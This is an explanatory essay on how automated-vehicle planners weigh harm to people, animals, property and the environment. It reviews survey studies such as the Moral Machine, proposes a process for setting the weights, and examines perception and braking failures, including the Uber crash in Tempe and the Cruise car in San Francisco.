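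This is good evidence that people think of such things without prompting, but weak evidence that they care about nature in particular, because someone who mentions "a city" may be thinking of pedestrians or shop windows. Participants never rated the two new items, which were added to the list after the survey.

### The choice experiment

A second study, *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, December 2025), reported quantitative results from a choice experiment with 89 participants. The researchers excluded two for failing attention and consistency checks. Most participants were students aged 18 to 24, and only 8% mainly travelled by car.

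Each participant read 24 of 30 written scenarios and, for each one, chose one of two actions by the car or neither. The actions differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, the victim's age, the legality of the car's action, and environmental harm. Each factor had four levels. The highest level of environmental harm meant major pollution and large-scale destruction of the surroundings and infrastructure.

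The resulting model works in two stages:

1. It sorts physical harm into a low group (none or a minor injury) and a high group (a severe injury or death). If the two actions fall into different groups, it picks the one in the low group.
2. If both are in the same group, it adds up the scores for all six items and picks the action with the higher total. It uses one set of scores for life-threatening cases and another for the rest.

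The researchers estimated the scores with a logit model, which turns the difference between two totals into the share of people expected to choose each action. Equal totals mean an even split, and a difference of 1 means that about 73% choose the higher one. The scores for environmental harm were:

| Environmental damage | Life-threatening cases | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0 | −0.34 |
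| Low | +0.49 | −0.32 |
| Moderate | −0.41 | −0.54 |
| High | −0.60 | −1.00 |

The scores reported by Gros and colleagues give little support for their conclusion that environmental damage counted for less when lives were at risk. They base it on the scores for high damage, which were −0.60 in life-threatening cases and −1.00 in others. But minimal damage also scored differently in the two kinds of case. Moving from minimal to high damage lowers the score by 0.60 in life-threatening cases and by 0.66 in others. If everything else is equal, the model predicts that 65% of people would avoid high damage in life-threatening cases and 66% in others.

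The positive score for low damage, which would mean that people preferred a little damage to almost none, isn't statistically significant and is probably noise. The same is true of the score for moderate damage in life-threatening cases.

The participants' direct answers were less favourable to the environment. Everyone said a car should always consider physical harm, but only 9% said it should always consider environmental harm. Environmental harm was also the item they most often said a car should never consider, chosen by 23%.

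### A traffic offence that outweighs a death

In life-threatening cases, a fatality scores −0.70 and a severe injury scores +0.45. Every action in these cases involved either a severe injury or a death, so only the difference of 1.15 between the scores matters. The positive score for a severe injury means only that people preferred it to a death.

The first stage of the model puts both outcomes in the same group, so the choice between them depends on the scores. Compare three actions that are otherwise alike:

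| Outcome | Score |
|---|---|
| Someone dies | −0.70 |
| Someone suffers a severe injury, with high environmental damage | 0.45 − 0.60 = −0.15 |
| Someone suffers a severe injury, and the car commits a minor traffic offence | 0.45 − 1.71 = −1.26 |

Environmental damage alone doesn't make the model rank the death as the better outcome, because −0.15 is higher than −0.70, but a minor traffic offence does. The study's example is briefly crossing into a bus lane to avoid an obstacle. A car using these scores would let someone die rather than cross into the bus lane, even if crossing would leave that person severely injured but alive.

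Environmental damage can also combine with another harm to make a severe injury score as badly as a death. For example, both outcomes score −1.69 if the injury comes with high environmental damage and severe trauma, and the death comes with minimal environmental damage and only moderate distress.

Few participants can have meant this, since all of them said that physical harm should always count. The scores are also open to doubt, because a minor offence scores worse than a moderate one (−1.24), such as speeding by 10 to 20 km/h. The gap of 0.56 in favour of the death is only about one and a half times the standard error of the minor offence's score. Many of the estimates were also so closely correlated that the data could hardly separate them. In the life-threatening model, 13 pairs had correlations above 0.8.

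Gros and colleagues dealt with this by removing or merging some of the scores before they tested predictions. The simplified models predicted 63.8% of choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy doesn't apply to the full set of published scores above. Agreement among participants was low, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.67. The researchers attribute the low agreement to genuine moral disagreement and describe the study as a first step that needs testing in simulations.

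A designer could fix the worst fault by giving death its own group in the first stage, so that a car never accepts a death to avoid an offence or a spill. The weight for environmental harm would still be hard to use, because it combines pollution with damage such as toppled light poles and cracked roads. The category nominally includes animals, but the descriptions that participants read don't mention them. A planner therefore can't learn from the study how much weight people give to a dog, or whether they would accept a higher risk to save a river than to save a light pole.

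### Ranking, adding or pricing

If people have strict priority, as under the German commission's rule, designers don't have to assign a numerical value to a river. But the rule is too strict in the case of the dog, and it suits ordinary driving even less, because a car that followed it would have to use any amount of extra energy for the smallest gain in safety.

A weighted sum avoids those extremes, but the weight has to cover very different kinds of harm. *Modeling Ethical and Operational Preferences in Automated Driving Systems* (Caballero, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2022) proposes a more orderly version, which arranges a driving system's objectives in a tree, chooses a measure for each one, and combines the measurements in a utility function. Such a tree could have separate branches for pollution, animals and property, which the Dutch category does not separate. The framework makes the trade-offs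 clear but leaves governments, manufacturers and passengers to choose weights that fit their own ethical views.

The weights can be based on monetary values. Governments already put a value on preventing a death when they decide whether to build a safer junction, and economists estimate the cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide. Caballero and colleagues cite research on both. Monetary values are useful for showing how little the emissions from a single manoeuvre matter. At $200 a tonne, the gram of carbon dioxide from waiting behind a cyclist costs $0.0002. If a serious injury costs $1 million, a one-in-a-million chance of causing one has an expected cost of $1, or 5,000 times as much.

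Putting a money value on property can have the ugly result that the planner steers towards a cyclist to spare an expensive car. In the pedestrian example with the occupant's weight at 0.5, option 2 (hitting the parked vehicle) has a total of 0.095 and option 3 (swerving towards the cyclist) has 0.131. Option 2 carries an 80% chance of hitting the parked vehicle. With a serious injury priced at $1 million, $20,000 of damage to that vehicle adds 0.016 to option 2, which still has the lower total. If the vehicle is a luxury car and the damage comes to $60,000, it adds 0.048, and the planner chooses option 3.

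As a compromise, the car could consider harm to animals, property and the environment only when choosing between trajectories whose risks to people are nearly the same. With a margin of 0.005, it would brake for the dog only if the van behind was at a reasonable distance. It would never steer towards the cyclist to save a luxury car, because the gap of 0.036 between options 2 and 3 far exceeds the margin. The designer could explain the margin to the public as the most extra risk that people should bear to protect animals, property or the environment.

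### A possible spill in the pedestrian example

Suppose the parked vehicle is a van carrying chemicals, and swerving into it has a 5% chance of causing a spill. Let s be the weight of the spill, where 1 is the worst human harm. The occupant's weight is still 0.5, so the totals are:

- option 1 (brake in lane): 0.243
- option 2 (swerve into the parked van): 0.095 + 0.05s
- option 3 (swerve towards the cyclist): 0.131

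Option 3 is better than option 2 only if s is above 0.72, so the car would turn towards the cyclist only if the designer regarded the spill as nearly three-quarters as bad as a certain serious injury. That value is much too high for a few litres of diesel on tarmac, but it may not be for a tank of pesticide beside a river. If the probability of a spill doubles to 10%, the threshold halves to 0.36.

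The limit of 0.05 on risk shifted onto someone uninvolved would rule out option 3. The car would then take option 2 unless s was above 2.96, in which case it would brake and probably hit the pedestrian.

Under a strict priority for people, the spill makes no difference here, because option 2 is better for people. But if the occupant's weight is 0.9, options 2 and 3 tie at 0.135. Even a cupful of spilled oil would then break the tie and send the car towards the cyclist. The margin has the same problem when the occupant's weight is close to 0.9. A designer can avoid this by adding a condition that the car must never shift a substantial risk from one person to another to reduce harm to things other than people.

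The planner will seldom have enough information to use s. It may detect a tanker or a hazard plate, but it can't detect what an ordinary van is carrying. Without such evidence, the term should usually be zero for a possible spill, because a guess could change who gets hurt.

Spills can also injure people, for example when fuel catches fire or a motorcyclist slips on oil. Those injuries should count in the risk to each person, and s should cover only the remaining harm, such as damage to soil, water and animals. Suppose a spill has a one-in-five chance of catching fire, and a fire would have a harm value of 0.5 for the pedestrian. This adds 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.005 to her risk in option 2. The total for people rises to 0.100, so the weight of the remaining environmental damage must exceed 0.62, down from 0.72, to change the choice.

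If the designer adds the fire to the pedestrian's risk but also leaves it in s, the planner counts her burns twice and turns towards the cyclist too readily. Under a strict priority, counting the fire only as environmental harm is a worse mistake, because the planner then ranks her burns below every injury from the collision itself and may ignore them completely.

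## Deciding who sets the weights

The car's choice in the pedestrian example depends on numbers that the formulas do not specify. These include the weight on the occupant's risk (w), the pedestrian's share of responsibility (r), the weight of a spill (s) and the limit on how much risk the car may shift onto someone uninvolved. No law sets these figures, so for now each manufacturer does. The alternatives are to ask the public, rely on experts' moral arguments, or have lawmakers decide.

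### Companies, experts and lawmakers

A manufacturer knows best what its sensors can detect and how its planner responds when a weight changes. But its customer is the occupant, not the cyclist. The company might set w high to attract customers or low to avoid lawsuits from pedestrians, and the cyclist would have no say either way. Krügel and Uhl add that a company can build a particular view of risk into its cars without being aware of it.

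Experts can give reasons for a weight and spot contradictions, but their arguments rarely produce a figure. Poszler and colleagues used experts' arguments to model how a car should share risk. Everyone gets an equal share in principle, though the car may take on more risk than pedestrians and cyclists. The model includes a list of value-laden terms that still need technical specifications, so somebody else has to supply the numbers. Experts also come from particular traditions. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that no moral framework is universally accepted, and notes that its ethical analysis draws mainly on Western philosophy and English-language research.

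Lawmakers have the strongest claim to decide, because voters can remove them and their rules bind every company. So far they have mostly avoided the question. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) compares UN, EU, German and British rules. Germany's ordinance on driverless cars, for instance, sometimes assumes a complete absence of risk and sometimes only an absence of unreasonable risk. Designers can't derive a weight from rules that don't make clear what "risk" means.

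Researchers, meanwhile, have asked the public on an enormous scale.

### The Moral Machine

In June 2016, a team based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology launched the Moral Machine, a website that works like a game. In each session, visitors face 13 dilemmas in which a driverless car is about to crash, and they decide whether it should stay on course or swerve. Each choice kills one group of up to five characters and spares another. The 20 kinds of character include babies, doctors, homeless people, criminals, dogs and cats.

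Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*. More than 2.3 million people took part, according to their manuscript.

The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as the characters' age, their number, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. To separate the factors, the researchers calculated how much more often people spared a group with a given feature than a group without it, averaged over the other factors. For age, the gap was 49 percentage points, so people spared the younger group about three times in four. This was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. People also favoured women, the fit and those of higher status, though less strongly, and they spared criminals less often than dogs.

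One of the weaker preferences, for sparing pedestrians over passengers, suggests a value of w slightly below 1. But the results show how often people chose one side, not how much extra risk to an occupant they would accept, so they can't distinguish 0.95 from 0.85. That difference matters because the choice in the pedestrian example changes at 0.9.

Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries that had at least 100 participants and found three clusters:

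- A Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe.
- An Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker there.
- A Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. People there had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women and the fit.

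The participants chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. The researchers say that policymakers should not treat the data as decisive, and suggest that the sample resembles the internet-connected people most likely to use driverless cars early. That helps somewhat in predicting sales, but the cars also endanger many people who would never visit such a website.

### A chance to ask for equal treatment

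The Moral Machine did not let visitors choose to treat both groups equally. A visitor who thought a car should ignore gender still had to choose whether it killed the man or the woman. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested how this affected the answers of 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. Some had to choose between two groups, as on the website, and their answers closely matched its results. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally.

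When people had to choose, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% took the third option when it was available. In another study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered age, gender and status. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the website had made people choose between black and white characters. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that people wanted racist cars.

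The Moral Machine team responded in *Nature* with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020). They accept that their participants could not ask for equality, but argue that Bigman and Gray's wording made it too attractive. The first two options mentioned killing, but the third, equal treatment, didn't. Fewer people might choose a car that treats children and older people equally if it were described as killing them indiscriminately. When Bigman and Gray used a more neutral wording, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

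The reply also includes unpublished data. After judging 13 dilemmas, 585,531 users adjusted sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Most still favoured humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally. For gender, fitness and status, the most common position was the midpoint, although users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas. The midpoint was also the most common position for passengers against pedestrians, which is about the closest these surveys come to supporting a w of 1.

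The slider results are weaker evidence than their number suggests. The website set each slider's starting position from the user's earlier choices, so people started from the same forced choices that Bigman and Gray had criticised. An extra analysis of only the users who moved a given slider gave similar results, but it doesn't remove the influence of the starting position.

Awad and colleagues also mention that group size was the only question where "treat equally" was not the most common answer among Bigman and Gray's respondents. This matches the figures in Paulo and Kirchmair's book but not Hölzer's reading of the supplementary data, so the rule to save the greater number probably still has public support.

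Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that most people want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics have no influence on the decision. Treating the man and the woman "equally" in this sense rules out some reasons for hitting one or the other, but it doesn't determine which of them the car hits. The car needs a second rule for that, such as staying on course, choosing at random or alternating.

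They gave 102 people dilemmas about gender, status and age, with one of these rules as the third option. Staying on course was the most popular at 76%, followed by random choice at 67% and alternation at 61%. Across the three rules, 90% chose the impartial option for gender and 74% for status, but only 41% did for age. The surveys together show how much the answer on age depends on the question:

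| Third option | Share who chose it for age |
|---|---|
| None (Moral Machine) | – |
| "Treat equally" (Bigman and Gray, study 1) | 77.3% |
| Ignore personal features (Bigman and Gray, study 2) | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate (Paulo and colleagues) | 41.2% |

The samples also differed, so wording may not explain the whole drop. Still, a regulator could find a majority for or against banning the use of age, depending on which survey it chose.

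The popularity of staying on course somewhat supports Hölzer's default of braking in the lane. In the pedestrian example, though, braking in the lane carries by far the highest total risk. Nobody in this study had to choose between staying on course and a swerve that would probably leave everyone unhurt.

### Drawings, animations and small risks

The format of a survey also matters. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed traffic scenarios to 204 people, mostly students, who rated from 1 to 5 how relevant various factors were to the car's decision. One group saw black-and-white drawings, and another saw colour 3D animations about a year later. Both groups also read a description, so the study doesn't show how text alone would compare.

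In a low-risk scenario about damage to the car, people who saw the drawing rated that damage at 3.81 and physical harm at 2.66. People who saw the animation rated the damage at 3.11 and physical harm at 3.38. A designer who turned these ratings into weights would rank damage to the car above physical harm if the ratings came from the drawing, but below it if they came from the animation.

Gros and colleagues interpret the animation results as more utilitarian because people who saw the animations put more emphasis on preventing harm. That is doubtful, since this group also rated social status as more relevant. More people found the animations relevant to driverless cars (75%, against 62% for the drawings), but viewers recognised the low-risk scenarios as low-risk only half the time, compared with 60% for the drawings. The formats differed in movement, colour and detail, and the groups took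 part at different times, so it isn't clear what caused the differences in their responses.

A planner deals with probabilities, and surveys that include probabilities produce different results from surveys about certain death. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021), in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, asked people to program a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury affected their choices.

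After a German survey in which people positioned a car between two other vehicles, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, compared almost 11,000 people in eight countries. In every country, the vast majority weighed the severity of a crash against its probability, roughly as a cost function does, rather than simply minimising the chance of one. The 2016 surveys had found a gap between the car people approve of and the car they would buy, but this study did not. Answers also hardly differed between countries, unlike in the Moral Machine experiment, where countries fell into clusters.

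People in every country studied gave cyclists no more protection than their greater vulnerability would justify, which counts against adding a further weight on top of accurate harm values. These studies are more useful to a designer than the Moral Machine because they cover the kind of choice the planner makes many times a second.

### Judging more than the outcome

Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine published the Agent-Deed-Consequence model of moral judgment in 2014. *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* (Rhim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) summarises it as a combination of three evaluations: a person's character, what the person does, and the consequences. When one of these is bad and the others are good, people have to weigh them against each other. Surveys about who lives and who dies rest on the narrower assumption that people care mainly about outcomes.

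A dilemma that Rhim and colleagues reproduce from an earlier study shows why this matters. A small car changes lanes into the path of a lorry. If the lorry driver brakes and turns, the car's driver dies and the lorry driver has minor injuries. If the lorry driver leaves the road and hits a pole, he is seriously hurt and nobody else is harmed. If only the consequences count, he should hit the pole. But the car's driver created the danger by being careless, and drivers are supposed to brake. Someone who chooses braking for those reasons doesn't necessarily think that a death is better than a serious injury.

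In a planner, the total risk represents the consequences, and a limit on steering danger towards someone uninvolved represents part of the deed. The agent is harder to represent because a car has no character, although the discount for responsibility covers the conduct of other road users. People may also judge the company. If two cars follow the same trajectory and crash in the same way, the public may well react differently when one company chose its weights openly and the other chose them to appeal to buyers.

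The model explains judgments but doesn't supply weights. The weights are difficult to estimate, as the Dutch choice experiment showed when a minor traffic offence outweighed a death. Rhim and colleagues themselves think it is too early to say what the cars ought to do.

### From preferences to rules

Even a perfect survey would show only what people prefer, but Krügel and Uhl offer an argument for giving those preferences authority. On a contract view of ethics, imposing a risk on people is justified only if they have agreed that it is acceptable. A planner trained on the judgments of a representative sample could count as a form of collective agreement. People would also make those judgments calmly, before they had a stake in a particular crash.

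The weakness of setting the weights by majority agreement is that cyclists may not have agreed to them. Surveys can also easily leave out the people most at risk. The 2021 German survey's sample was representative for ages 18 to 69, so it excluded children and people in their seventies and eighties, and 93% of participants had a driving licence.

The way a regulator combines the survey answers can also decide what the car does. Suppose 60% of people want a w of 1 and 40% want 0.5. The median and the mean are both reasonable summaries of these answers. If the regulator uses the median, w is 1 and the car in the pedestrian example swerves towards the cyclist. If it uses the mean, w is 0.8 and the car hits the parked vehicle instead.

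Public preferences can also reflect prejudice. In the Moral Machine, people from more economically unequal countries favoured high-status characters more strongly. Programming cars to do the same would turn an existing injustice into a rule about who gets hurt. The slider results suggest that many participants wouldn't want this, and Paulo and colleagues cite research in which people were outraged by cars programmed to kill members of one group, even a group they didn't favour themselves. Some weights should therefore be ruled out however people vote, as German and EU rules already do for weights based on personal characteristics.

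Those bans also make national differences less of a problem. A car driving from Germany into France would move from the Western cluster to the Southern one, but the clusters differ mostly over age, gender, fitness and status. Countries still differ over responsibility. People in countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, so a value of r that seems fair in one country may seem harsh in another. Operators could change r at a border, much as cars already follow different speed limits.

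Regulators still have reason to consider the public's views. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (2024) defends a role for evidence about people's moral views in regulating the cars, and answers some criticisms of the Moral Machine. Awad and colleagues argue that if people reject the rules, they may reject the cars as well. They also warn that a government that refuses to favour children must be ready to explain its decision when a car kills a child.

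It is better to ask people after they have heard the arguments. People who have to explain why they would save executives over homeless people may well drop that preference, though they may still want to protect cyclists. The philosophers Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane have proposed a method of this kind, in which policymakers test public preferences against ethical theories and revise both. Organisers choose the speakers, and confident members can dominate a small group, but these problems are easier to correct than those of an online survey that collects a million quick answers without reasons.

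### A workable procedure

Each of the four sources could do the part it is suited to:

1. Parliament sets the limits. It bans weights based on personal characteristics, caps the risk that a car may shift onto someone uninvolved, and names a regulator to fill in the rest.
2. Manufacturers and independent engineers propose several sets of weights. They run each set through the same simulated scenarios and report the injuries to occupants, pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles.
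3. The regulator consults a panel of citizens drawn by lot, with extra places for people who walk, cycle or use wheelchairs, and with members who speak for children. Experts present opposing arguments. A representative survey, using more than one wording and format, checks whether the panel's conclusions would surprise everyone else.
4. The regulator decides, and a minister who answers to parliament signs the decision. If it departs from the panel's advice, the regulator explains why in writing.
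5. The regulator publishes the weights, the harm curves they belong with, the expected effect on each group of road users and any dissenting opinions.
6. The regulator reviews the weights every two years, and sooner if one group's injuries rise or the harm estimates change.

In the second step, people would compare results instead of abstract numbers, since few could say what weight equality deserves. Many more could discuss a result such as Geisslinger's finding that his equality rule, used alone, protected vulnerable road users best but caused much more harm to the car.

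The harm curves need to be published because a weight means little without them. If engineers switch from a curve for serious injuries to one for deaths, the car can take a different path even with the same w. If the curves weren't published, a company could keep the official weight but change its effect by adjusting the estimates.

Manufacturers may object that a regulator will take years to do all this while their cars are already on the road. An interim rule would largely address that. Equal weight for everyone is the obvious candidate, since it complies with the EU ranking rule and matches the most common slider position.

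The simulations may also show that some disputes don't affect what the car does. With a cap of 0.05 on risk shifted onto someone uninvolved, the car in the pedestrian example hits the parked vehicle whether w is 0.5 or 1. A panel split between those two values could set that question aside for now and discuss the cap.

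## Putting the framework into a real vehicle

A weight on a pedestrian's risk has no effect unless the software detects her. In the pedestrian example, braking in the lane gives her a risk of 0.240. If the perception software misses her, the planner counts her risk as 0 on every trajectory, and multiplying 0 by a larger weight still gives 0. Wrong predictions, slow software and slippery roads can also prevent carefully chosen weights from working.

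### Missed and misclassified people

Engineers often grade perception software by the share of objects it finds and the share of its detections that are real. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) shows how these figures can mislead. In one recorded street scene with nine objects, a detector made no false detections but missed four objects, including a cyclist. The researchers had raised the speeds in the recording so that the car was on course for a collision. The usual scores would have been the same if the detector had missed a distant parked car instead of the cyclist.

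Their own metric first identifies which missed objects the car might hit, then multiplies the score for that moment by a factor for the worst likely result: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. Missing the cyclist reduces the score to 0. This makes a dangerous miss hard to overlook, although missing ten cyclists would score no worse than missing one.

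An object that first appears in a car's records close by, when the sensors had a clear view of it from further away, indicates late detection. A label that keeps changing indicates misclassification. Engineers can address these problems by combining different kinds of sensor, keeping an object's past path when its label changes, and having the car treat an unidentified moving object as a person until the evidence rules that out. This causes some needless braking.

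### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she crossed a road away from a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a safety driver, so it was not driverless, but the software was in control. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official report on the crash.

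The radar detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), and the software first classified her as a vehicle. It then switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object (Streetsblog USA, 2019). These labels imply different paths, since a vehicle usually follows its lane and a person on foot may cross it. The software never predicted her path correctly, and its designers had not accounted for jaywalkers. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the software identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

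Braking at that point would have made the impact less severe. But Uber's engineers had added a feature called action suppression to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. As IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes, the feature delayed any planned braking for one second while it alerted the safety driver. The driver had been watching a video and braked only after the impact.

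The changing labels show that the software predicted where an object would go based on its guess about what the object was. The suppression shows that Uber chose to deal with false alarms by delaying emergency braking and relying on a person to intervene during the delay. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut back to one safety driver per car. The NTSB named inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of the drivers among the contributing factors.

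The suppression worked rather like a weight in a cost function, though neither design choice was one. It spared occupants some unnecessary hard stops but made the car stop later when someone really was in the road.

Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, as Fortune (2019) reported. Although this is the company's own estimate for a crash it had already studied, it suggests that the sensors had supplied enough information and that the software had used it badly.

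### Hidden people and missing facts

A child behind a parked van is hidden from the sensors, so better classification doesn't help. The car can identify such hidden areas by checking for road or pavement that is on the map but out of the sensors' view. The planner can then allow for somebody coming out of one by choosing a speed from which the car could stop in time. If a person might appear 10 metres ahead, and the brakes take half a second to respond, that speed is about 36 km/h on a dry road and 31 km/h on a wet one.

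The designer has to estimate the probability that someone is hidden behind a van, because assuming a child behind every van would slow traffic to a crawl on many streets. That probability should be higher beside a school at 8:30 in the morning than on a ring road at midnight.

Even up close, a car's camera cannot count the people asleep in the back of a van or see how full a tanker is. In Europe, a camera could read the number on a tanker's orange plate that identifies its cargo, such as 1203 for petrol. But an empty, uncleaned tanker carries the same plate as a full one.

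In such cases, the software uses a default value, which can be recognised because it stays the same whatever the sensors detect. Defaults can decide who gets hurt. In the pedestrian example with the occupant's weight at 0.5, suppose a spill counts as much as the worst human harm. The car swerves into the parked van if the default probability of a spill is 3%, but towards the cyclist if it is 5%, with the choice changing at 3.6%. Designers should publish these defaults along with the weights and test how often they change the car's choice.

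### Predictions that turn out wrong

A pedestrian at the kerb will probably either wait or cross. A forecast with a single peak averages the two and may put her halfway across the lane, where she is least likely to stop. The software can instead keep separate forecasts, such as a 70% chance that she waits and a 30% chance that she crosses, and calculate the risk for each.

Forecasts are too confident if people turn up outside the predicted area more often than the software expects. If the software gives areas a 95% chance of containing a cyclist, but cyclists are inside them only 80% of the time, the collision probabilities are unreliable. Engineers can widen the forecasts until the two figures match. They should do this separately for pedestrians, cyclists and cars, because widening only the pedestrians' forecasts would make the driverless car steer closer to cyclists and other cars.

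### Stopping from 50 km/h

Once the software has recognised a danger, the car needs time to act on it. At 50 km/h, it travels 13.9 metres a second. If half a second passes between the moment a person becomes visible and the moment the brakes bite, the car covers about 7 metres at full speed. It then needs a braking distance of

v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed in metres per second, μ is the friction between tyre and road, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². The friction values in the table come from Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*. Their value for a dry road is generous.

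| Surface | Friction | Braking distance | Total with half-second delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1.0 | 10 m | 17 m |
| Wet | 0.65 | 15 m | 22 m |
| Snow | 0.35 | 28 m | 35 m |
| Ice | 0.15 | 66 m | 73 m |

If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car will reach her in 1.1 seconds without braking. With braking, it will hit her at about 21 km/h on the dry road and 34 km/h on the wet one. At 40 km/h, it would stop in time on the dry road and hit her at about 6 km/h on the wet one. Driving 10 km/h slower beforehand would probably help her more than any weight the planner applies after she steps out.

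The same calculation helps explain the Tempe crash. With 5.6 seconds' warning, a car could have stopped from any legal speed on a dry road. With 1.2 seconds, it could have stopped only from below about 49 km/h. Holding back the brakes for one of those seconds left 0.2 seconds, less than the half-second delay assumed here.

A growing delay between sensor readings and brake commands in a car's logs indicates that the car doesn't have enough time to plan. Engineers can shorten the delay by having the planner compare fewer trajectories or prepare an emergency stop in advance. When the planner can't finish in time, the car should make that prepared stop rather than follow an old plan that doesn't account for the danger.

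### Steering and braking with the same tyres

A car can sometimes steer around a person when it cannot stop in time. In the 15-metre case, about 0.6 seconds remain after the delay. If the car used all its grip for steering, it could move sideways by about 1.6 metres on the dry road and 1.1 metres on the wet one. A car 1.8 metres wide, heading straight for a person half a metre wide, needs to move about 1.15 metres to miss her. It would narrowly miss her on the dry road and clip her on the wet one. A real car would move less than these figures suggest, because the sideways force takes time to build up.

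Braking and steering also share the tyres' available grip. As a rough rule, the squares of the fractions used for each cannot add up to more than 1. A car that uses 80% of its grip to brake has 60% left for steering, and one that uses 95% has only about 31%. Two of the options in the pedestrian example combine braking with a swerve, so the planner has to check that the tyres have enough grip for both before it compares the risks.

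Arab and colleagues simulated a car that approaches a T-junction at 30 to 72 km/h as a slow lorry blocks the way. They tried 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision on a high-friction road. Braking alone avoided the crash in 45% of them and evasive steering in 81%. The average impact speed fell from 18.9 km/h to about 9 km/h. No manoeuvre succeeded more than 27% of the time when the collision was 0.7 seconds away or less, but steering always succeeded when it was more than 1.3 seconds away.

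In only 1.9% of the combinations, the car could not avoid a crash but could still make the impact milder. At this junction, the car nearly always either avoided the collision or crashed hard, so a planner could rarely choose a gentler crash.

This is evidence against Hölzer's recommendation to always brake in the lane, but it has gaps. The simulation assumes that perception works and includes no cyclists or pedestrians whom a swerve might endanger. The figures for braking also look too low at higher speeds. By the study's own formula, a car at 60 km/h can stop with 0.85 seconds to spare, yet Arab and colleagues report that braking avoided no collisions above about 56 km/h. If the reported result is wrong, it exaggerates the benefit of steering.

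They also rank seven kinds of loss, from a dissatisfied customer at the bottom to a death at the top. Environmental loss comes fifth, above serious damage to the car and below injury to people. They class it as reversible, which is doubtful for a river polluted with pesticide. The main losses in their junction case study are damage to the car, injury and death, so it doesn't test how they rank environmental harm.

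On slippery roads, the car loses these options. With one second left and friction below 0.3, the simulated car could not avoid the lorry at any speed tested. The car can detect poor grip when its wheels slip or it slows less than the software commanded. The planner should then discard trajectories that need more grip than the road offers and, above all, slow the car before an emergency arises.

### The Cruise car in San Francisco

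A driverless car's software also controls what the car does after a collision. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her, in an impact the company described as unavoidable. The software then misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact, and the car pulled forward about 20 feet (6 metres), dragging her. She was injured but survived.

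The car reached 7.7 mph (12 km/h) while trying to pull over to the kerb for safety, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, which reports the findings of the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software had also failed to recognise that the car was already in the lane beside the kerb. One camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and never classified or tracked her. Exponent found no fault with the sensors.

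At 12 km/h, a car takes nearly two seconds to cover 20 feet, enough time for a planner that runs ten times a second to make almost 20 new plans. But replanning doesn't correct a mistake if every plan starts from the same wrong information.

The crash shows the risk of making pulling over the standard response and letting one uncertain classification trigger it. Pulling over makes sense after a puncture or a scraped door, but after hitting a person, the car should stay still until someone has established where the person is. According to Fox Business, the car failed to do so because it misidentified the woman's location, the part of the car that had hit her, and its own location.

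The usual risk calculation supports staying still. Suppose, with invented numbers, that stopping in the lane adds a 0.001 chance of serious injury from a rear-end crash, and that moving with someone under the car has a harm value of 0.5. The car should then stay still if the chance that someone is underneath is more than 1 in 500. Right after the car hits a pedestrian, its software could hardly ever put the chance lower than that.

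### A car that will not move

A planner must accept some risk for the car to set off at all, even though a designer who has studied these failures may want to avoid every risk. A sign of an overcautious planner is a car that stands still or keeps stopping when nobody is close. The car may then block an ambulance or tempt drivers behind it to overtake dangerously.

The remedy is to set the risk limit above zero and estimate the risk that waiting creates. The car can also creep forward to see round an obstruction.

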